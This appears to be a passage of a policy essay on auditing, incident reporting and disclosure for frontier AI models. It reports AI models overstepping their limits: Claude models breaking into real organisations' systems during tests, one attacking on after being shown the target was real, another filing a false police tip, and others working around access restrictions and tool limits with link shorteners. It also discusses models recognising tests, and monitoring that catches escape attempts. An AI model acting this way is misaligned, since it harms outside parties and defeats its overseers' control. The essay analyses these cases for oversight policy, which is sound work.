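Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues at length that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. The report claims that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if one of these claims were wrong.

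The third claim rests on four arguments, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way these models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic judges that each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. This is reasonable if the arguments can fail separately. If two tests would each miss a badly misaligned model 20% of the time, and their misses are independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. But the figure stays at 20% if both fail for the same reason, for example because the model recognises tests and behaves well during them. Anthropic lists models' ability to recognise tests among the report's limitations.

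METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and call their paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. A New York auditor in a similar position would have read an employer's case for the fairness of its tool, including some confidential passages, without seeing the applicants' records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

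Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

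The reasons for the verdict matter more than the verdict itself, because if a model is safe only for lack of the capability to do great harm, the next model may not be, and Anthropic builds more capable models every few months. Circumstances also mattered in an earlier review. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who must decide before release doesn't have that evidence.

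METR's access has since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team's six members work on Anthropic's premises and that the company can no longer veto what they publish. METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give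 early warning. Outside opinions like this are useful because a company has an interest in deciding that it has not crossed its own threshold.

### The White House accord

METR's reviews took place because Anthropic invited them. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates at first, but in December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

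- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The auditors are due a month before the standards, so an auditor who starts on time may have only a timetable to audit against. The standards are also internal, so a company could set itself an easy one and pass. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules, which may improve matters.

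None of the commitments mentions discrimination or privacy. "Model safety" is vague enough for an auditor to include them, but a company that asks its auditor only about catastrophic risk would also meet the deadline. Similarly, a New York bias audit does not test whether a model would help with a weapon.

### Comparing the two kinds of audit

| | Bias audit under Local Law 144 | METR's October review |
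|---|---|---|
| Independence | No financial interest in the employer or vendor, but either may choose the auditor | A nonprofit, working at the company's invitation |
| Access | Results for real applicants, or test data if there are too few | The internal version of the company's risk report |
| Standard | A fixed formula with no pass mark | The reviewers' judgement of the company's argument |
| Publication | The employer must post the rates and ratios | METR published its review, which Anthropic could have vetoed |
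| Consequences | Fines for a missing audit, none for a low ratio | None that METR could impose |

Independence is the most disputed of these. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail the independence test that accountants must pass. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

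The last point is the most serious, and the new terms don't address it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require some redactions, and nothing obliges it to continue the arrangement. On social ties, the October review is some evidence against SE Gyges, since METR called the central argument of Anthropic's report inadequate when Anthropic could have blocked publication. Still, friendship may affect which questions an auditor asks, and readers can't see that in a published review. New York's rules on financial interests would be easy to copy for frontier audits, but they wouldn't detect friendships.

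The clearest lesson from New York is that the audited company should not decide whether an audit is due. The accord has the same weakness because it binds only companies that chose to sign, and Amazon and Microsoft did not. The problem should be easier to solve for frontier models, because only a few companies train the most capable ones and a government could list them. New York, by contrast, has a vast number of employers, and the city can't see what software each one uses.

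Someone also has to check the audits. Two public bodies looked at the same 32 companies, and one found one problem while the other found 17, so the wording of the law doesn't explain the difference. A government that collected frontier audits but employed nobody able to spot their flaws would probably do no better than the city did. It couldn't rely on complaints either, because the public knows even less about a developer's internal models than job applicants know about their scores.

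The impact ratio can't be used to audit catastrophic risk. It works for a hiring tool because an auditor can count the tool's thousands of decisions, whereas a catastrophe may never have happened, and its absence is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After n independent trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 runs without a disaster, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 disasters in a million runs. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use, which is false if the model detects tests and behaves differently during them. An auditor of catastrophic risk therefore has to judge an argument that the model is safe, which takes more expertise and more access than calculating an impact ratio.

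Some parts of the argument can be measured, though. A developer can plant forbidden actions in its own systems and record what share of them its monitors catch, and Anthropic evaluates its monitoring in its report. A rule could require every developer to calculate that share in the same way and publish it, much as New York requires every covered employer to publish the same ratio. The share would be far less informative than a probability of catastrophe, but outsiders could compare it between companies and from year to year.

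### Legal protection for uninvited testers

In both kinds of audit, the company gives the auditor access. Researchers also test AI systems uninvited, and they risk losing their accounts or being sued. Sending a hiring site matching applications from invented people may break its rules on false identities, and checking whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen may break the provider's rules on dangerous requests. Either test can look like abuse to the company.

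*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Developers would not sue these testers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Because companies might favour friendly researchers, the paper suggests that independent bodies such as universities could decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

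American law already gives some protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to use fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination. A federal court held that breaking a site's terms of use is not in itself a crime under the federal computer fraud law. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But it is unclear whether a test for racial bias counts as security research, and neither the ruling nor the policy prevents a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract.

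A criminal could claim to be a researcher to get these protections. This is a bigger worry for weapons than for hiring, because someone who gets past a chatbot's filters may obtain working instructions, while a test of a hiring tool produces a table of acceptance rates. A legal safe harbour handles this fairly well, since a court can later examine what the person did with the results. Protecting accounts is riskier because the company has to decide while the requests are still arriving. It could reasonably protect bias testers with few conditions and ask those who test for weapons to register first.

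## Incident reporting: which failures must be reported and to whom

Even a good audit misses faults, and some come to light only when something goes wrong. Incident reporting is meant to prevent the same failure from happening again. Someone records the event, compares it with others, traces it to a cause and tells everyone who might have the same problem how to fix it. Advocates hope this will also reduce catastrophic risk, because a small failure today may have the same cause as a much larger one later.

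### How a report can prevent the next failure

Advocates of incident reporting usually point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken an ambiguous clearance as permission to descend early. Six weeks before, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's. In 1976 the United States created a system for sharing such warnings. Pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for honest mistakes that pilots report promptly.

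AI developers have begun to take similar steps, mostly voluntarily. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs.

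Anthropic found three such break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that the scan missed a batch of transcripts, which the company came across in August while gathering material for METR. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing the four cases was useful because any one of them might have looked like an accident, but the same outside partner had built all the tests involved.

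The model's behavior was also a cause, along with the faulty setup. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. So the company also needed a safeguard for models that behave badly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also published the transcript so that others could study it, which is the closest equivalent here to what NASA does for pilots.

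### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which came out on 9 October, describes four further kinds of failure:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
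- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. The best-documented case involves a police site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes its instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude filled in the site's tip form. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page.

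The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police found the message in their records only after Anthropic told them. They called the delay "unacceptable".

Nobody has explained why the tip went to spam, so the next one might reach a detective. A detective who received this one could have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person who fit the description. Osorio's arrest over a face recognition match shows how much harm can result when officers act on weak evidence.

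Anthropic attributes most of the failures in its report to persistence, its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Persistence doesn't explain the false tip well, because the instructions allowed Claude to use forms and it had no restriction to work around. A clearer instruction might have been enough to prevent the tip.

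Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House, notified each agency and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. The directive could help other companies learn from these cases, if they now check what their own agents do on live websites.

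### What the laws require

It is doubtful that any AI incident law obliged Anthropic to report the false tip. California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
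- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Only the clause on deception applies before somebody gets hurt. A report must give the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to identify a cause or a remedy. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, but this penalty doesn't apply to frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less.

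The European Union's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and for general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the duty for high-risk systems. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must report serious incidents to the authority that supervises products in the country where the harm occurred. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before informing the authority. These rules are better suited to learning from a failure than California's, which require only notification.

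The European Commission expected the duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems to apply from August 2026. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a later amendment that postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. It is unclear how much the reporting duty can achieve before those rules take effect. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report to the EU's AI Office instead, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports.

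Anyone can report a harm or near harm to the AI Incident Database, a public website whose editors group reports about the same event. One entry concerns OpenAI's decision not to alert Canadian police to a user who later carried out a school shooting. It includes the company's account, O'Leary's *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (2026).

| Scheme | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
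| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | No, but an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish |
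| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | No general duty to publish |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm | None | The database's editors | Yes |

### Four events under each scheme

The next table applies the schemes to the false tip and three invented events, assuming that each event took place where the scheme applies and that the model is large enough to count as a frontier model in California.

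| Event | SB 53 | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip that goes to spam | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hiring tool that rejects women | No | Yes, if on a large scale | Possibly, if it runs on such a model | Yes, if someone finds out |
| Chatbot that encourages self-harm, with the user in hospital | No | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
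| Stolen weights, with nobody hurt yet | No | No | Yes, under the code | Only if the theft becomes public |

The false tip meets none of the legal triggers for reporting because it caused no serious harm. If detectives had acted on it and an innocent person had gone to jail, Europe might have required a report, but California still would not have required one unless someone was injured.

Biased hiring is one of the Commission's examples of a reportable incident, even though the harm is indirect and a human makes the final decision. But the Commission wants reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. A tool that excludes women clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a tool that selects 40% of men and 28% of women qualifies, since it disadvantages women without excluding them. New York would require the employer to publish the ratio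 of those rates but not to act on it, whereas a European report would reach an authority that can demand changes.

The chatbot case shows why Europe needs both reporting duties. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so the duty on high-risk systems would not cover it. The duty on general-purpose models can, because a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health that the AI causes indirectly. The Commission's guidance on high-risk systems counts hospital treatment and serious psychological illness as serious harm to health. California's reporting rule may not cover the case, because one injured user falls far short of a catastrophe and a chatbot that gives terrible advice is not necessarily out of its developer's control.

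SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft but, oddly, doesn't require them to report a theft until someone is injured or killed as a result. By then the thieves may have copied the weights many times. A broader definition of the same kind of incident, which also covers damage to property, applies only to the Act's whistleblower protections. The European code is much better on this point because it gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights.

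California law probably wouldn't have required reports of the break-ins either. They injured nobody, and the clause on deception doesn't apply because Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of them. California's law is meant to address catastrophic risk, but it leaves out some of the clearest failures of control so far.

### Small failures as warnings

The January break-in is the best evidence that a small failure could have warned of larger ones. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6, so its attacks on the company's website probably came later, in tests from the same partner. If Anthropic had noticed the break-in at the time, it could have checked the partner's other tests and perhaps prevented those attacks, but nobody noticed for about seven months. Like United's near miss, the case shows what reporting might have achieved.

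Otherwise, Anthropic disclosed the serious break-ins first, in July and September, and the milder failures in October. After the break-ins, it also searched its recent internal tests and found several faulty setups that models had made use of without compromising any outside system. This search came too late to warn of the break-ins, but it was still valuable because a more capable model might have done more harm with the same faults.

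For incident reporting to reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk, the two must also share a cause. The false tip and the break-ins share one, since in both cases a model acted on real websites and the developer found out much too late. Better monitoring would reduce both problems, and would matter even more if a future model tried to escape control. A biased hiring tool has little in common with either, so many reports about it could help job applicants without revealing anything about weapons or loss of control. A shared benefit is therefore plausible for some failures, but nobody has yet measured whether reporting AI incidents reduces either kind of harm.

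In both California and Europe, the usual 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the company discovers it. Anthropic reported the false tip nine days after discovering it, which would have met both deadlines, but the tip had already gone unnoticed for 72 days. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of searching. A company that never reads its transcripts could therefore report nothing and look safer than one that scans 481 million of them.

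Victims can't fill the gap because they often don't know that a failure occurred. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own records and did not know it, and job applicants usually don't know when they have received a biased score. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page for California's reporting portal, invites the public to report critical safety incidents, but few people outside a company would learn of one.

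Publicity can also discourage companies from reporting. Anthropic's disclosure led the police to rebuke it publicly, and OpenAI faces a lawsuit after its agents allegedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test in July. Confidential reporting reduces this deterrent. The California Legislature also worried that published reports might threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident, so SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

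California keeps more of what is reported confidential than aviation does. NASA hides who made a mistake but publishes what went wrong, so other pilots can learn from it. California's yearly summary will anonymise and aggregate the reports, leaving out trade secrets and sensitive security details. Because there are only a few frontier developers, the state may have to remove almost everything useful to prevent readers from guessing which company is involved. Officials may pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the Act sets up no channel for warning other developers. If two companies used the same faulty test, the second might never hear about the first one's report.

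### The case for narrow triggers

A law requiring reports of every failure would not solve these problems. The Commission's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, unexpected behaviour and temporary downtime, which are all routine in AI systems. The Commission defends its narrow reading of the Act on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action.

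Reports of minor failures could overwhelm the agency that receives them. Suppose a developer's models carry out 10 million tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 breaks an instruction in some minor way. The developer would then file 1,000 reports a day. An official who spends 20 minutes on each can read 24 in an eight-hour day, so the agency would need about 42 officials for this developer alone, and they might become less attentive to the few reports that matter. New York's poor record with a much smaller caseload is a reason to doubt that such an agency would cope.

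Broad triggers also cost developers money, since employees have to write the reports and lawyers will want to check them. Large companies can absorb this cost more easily than small ones, and California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. If every discovery creates paperwork and a risk of fines, developers also have an incentive to look for fewer problems.

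These are good reasons for not requiring a separate report on each chatbot error, but they don't justify all of California's exclusions. Thefts of frontier weights and break-ins at outside organisations should be rare, so requiring developers to report them immediately would produce few reports. For minor failures, developers could publish periodic counts along with the number of transcripts they searched, so that a company that finds more failures because it searches more doesn't appear less safe. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Those summaries could include the counts.

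## Publishing and withholding information about AI systems

Developers know many things about their models that they could publish, including counts of minor failures, the contents of the training data, the results of safety tests and the plans for handling a dangerous model. Publication lets outsiders check a company's claims. But some of this information would also help criminals, and the problem has become pressing now that AI models find security flaws that experts missed for decades.

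### What outsiders can check

Disclosure can help with both kinds of harm because different readers look for different things in the same document. A patients' group could search a list of training data for medical records, and a biosecurity expert could search it for papers on making viruses more infectious. Detailed test results would show whether a developer had checked for hiring bias only with bare prompts, which Karvonen and Marks found misleading, and how hard it had tried to get its model to help with a weapon. Employees and journalists can hold a company to the promises in its published safety plan. But companies can still leave out the worst parts. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that were missing from the public risk report.

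The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on. A team from Stanford and other universities gives each company one point for each of 100 items it makes public about how it builds its model, how the model works and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave IBM 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average across 13 companies was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release and the effects of that use.

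Part of the fall may come from changes in method, since the team introduced new indicators and scored several companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) says that seven companies, including IBM, wrote their own transparency reports, while the team prepared reports for the other six, including xAI, Midjourney and Anthropic. A company that writes its own report can disclose extra facts in the process. These differences hardly excuse the lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, which publish nothing about their data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

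IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the best score in the first edition, in 2023, was only 54. Customers may explain some of the difference between companies, since a bank can demand answers before it signs a contract and someone using a free chatbot cannot. The four companies that sell to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine on the part of the index that covers how companies build their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

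A company earns the same point for publishing a terrible test result as for publishing a good one, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. New York's impact ratios suggest that publishing a bad result may change little if nobody has to act on it. Still, security is a weak reason for many of the gaps in what companies publish. The 13 companies publish almost nothing about their models' effects on society or the environment, and knowing how much electricity a model uses wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

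### The encryption flaws of December 2026

Publishing a method of attack can enable anyone who reads it to use it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps bank transfers, private messages and medical records unreadable to eavesdroppers. The companies made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

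The case for secrecy is unusually strong here. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so everyone who relies on an affected algorithm has to replace it, whereas a programmer can often correct a software flaw in a few lines. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to newer standards. An attacker who had the method could use it until then. The newer standards rest on different mathematics, so others can protect themselves by adopting them without knowing which algorithm is weak.

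But they can't tell how urgent the job is. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA described the discoveries as a "significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive data. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner authorised a payment, and the companies haven't said whether the weaknesses affect it. A hospital with ten old systems and money to replace two can't know which two matter most.

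Anthropic had acted quite differently in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because the discoverer can share the code and anyone can check that it recovers secret keys. The AES result was harder to check, but experts at least had something to examine, whereas in December they had to trust two companies and the US government.

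It is sensible to publish an attack when nobody depends on the broken algorithm and to withhold it when much of the internet does. But this rule leaves the companies and the US government to decide what everyone else may know. The Rupture Brief objects to this, and people outside the United States have the most reason to share that objection.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It could also turn flaws into working attacks. In one test on the Firefox browser it produced 181, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026). SC Media's *Why Anthropic was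 right to form Project Glasswing* notes that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched at launch, so a public release would have given attackers the means to find them too.

Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders under a programme called *Project Glasswing*. Access widened in three steps:

- In April, 11 launch partners received it, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. So did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.
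- In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes.
- In October, it replaced the arrangement with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

Some surprising bodies had to wait for access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using the model but that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American banks and power plants defend themselves, had no access. British banks had no access in late May, when the governor of the Bank of England called this "very important", according to CX Today. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was to be the first EU body to get access, but only in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

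An unauthorised group also gained access to the restricted model through an outside contractor, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Resilient Cyber. Each organisation that Anthropic gives access to may help defend more people, but it is also another possible way in for intruders.

### Whether ordinary users were safer

Glasswing may well reduce both present and catastrophic harms, because a patch blocks both small and catastrophic attacks that use the same flaw. How much it helps depends largely on how many flaws the programme has fixed.

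VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to the maintainers of the affected software but were not marked as fixed. VulnCheck compared the 217 with all 37,966 findings and called the result a staggering failure. It sells data on security flaws, which may explain some of the harshness.

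The comparison with 37,966 is unfair, because most of those findings are unchecked suspicions. Anthropic's dashboard gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude suspected a flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

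Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 includes only patched flaws also labelled "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck counted 15 new fixes between September and November, but Anthropic's own total rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629.

Even on Anthropic's figures, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. That is twice the share in May, when Openwall (2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports, but the number of unpatched reported flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic has also confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. Finding flaws now takes little effort, but people still have to check and correct them.

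Many of those people are volunteers, and they bear much of the burden. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had worked through, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%, so Claude's labels are a poor guide to what to fix first. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model but only $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. Maintainers can use the credits to write patches, but not to pay people to review them.

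The ledger leaves out the fixes that the selected firms made to their own products, where the public benefit is much clearer. One Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified, according to Mozilla, as quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Anyone who updated the browser got the protection without using the model. According to Anthropic's first progress report on the programme, a partner bank also used the model to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

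Restriction thus protected ordinary people mainly as customers of the selected firms, a large group because almost everyone uses something made by Apple, Google or Microsoft. People who depend on a regional bank's software or an unusual medical device probably gained much less. Schneier and Lie worry that the model does worst on such systems when unaided, but that an attacker with specialist knowledge could get the most out of it there. They also object that a private company decided which infrastructure to defend first.

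Nobody has measured how many attacks the restriction prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest were of much use to them. The number would also be low if defenders had patched the flaws in time, so it doesn't show whether the restriction prevented many attacks.

### Downloadable weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The main objection is that the company can't take it back. Anthropic can close an account or tighten a filter overnight, but it couldn't delete a model from thousands of private hard disks. Users can also retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the company has no log of what they do with it. This lack of control increases the risk of catastrophe if the model can help with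 a biological weapon, and it contributes to present harm when someone uses an image model to make fake nude pictures of a classmate.

The missing log also protects privacy. A doctor can ask a local model about a patient, or an immigrant about a visa, without sending the question to a company that might store it, lose it or hand it over. Access to weights also helps outside researchers. Karvonen and Marks, for example, could correct hiring bias only in the models whose weights they had. A small firm or a foreign government that has the weights doesn't depend on an American company's permission to use the model.

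The announcement of Mythos revived calls to restrict open weights. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that such calls reduce many unknowns to one simple policy, which could leave defenders less prepared. It cites similar fears in 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2. Those fears were exaggerated, but this is weak evidence about a model that finds flaws in every major operating system. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a better argument, that export controls and gated releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies and could draw money and political attention away from patching and better infrastructure.

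The opposing view is that dangerous models should be controlled somewhat like nuclear material. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner describes the three parts of this approach: tracking advanced chips, locking up the weights of models that could be misused, and building safeguards into the models themselves. Toner accepts that each may have a place but rejects nonproliferation as the general strategy.

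### Does limited access weaken resilience?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, have made the most developed case against relying on restriction. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, from 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. By resilience they mean a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They apply this to restricted models in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

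1. Open weights and widespread paid access put the public at most a few months behind the most capable models.
2. Restriction can therefore delay attackers by only a few months.
3. When the delay ends, a society is safe only if its defences have improved in the meantime.
4. Improving them requires many defenders to have good AI tools, and restriction withholds the tools from them too.

Anthropic's own forecasts support the first two steps. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need access to the best tools. By then it had given access to about 200 organisations.

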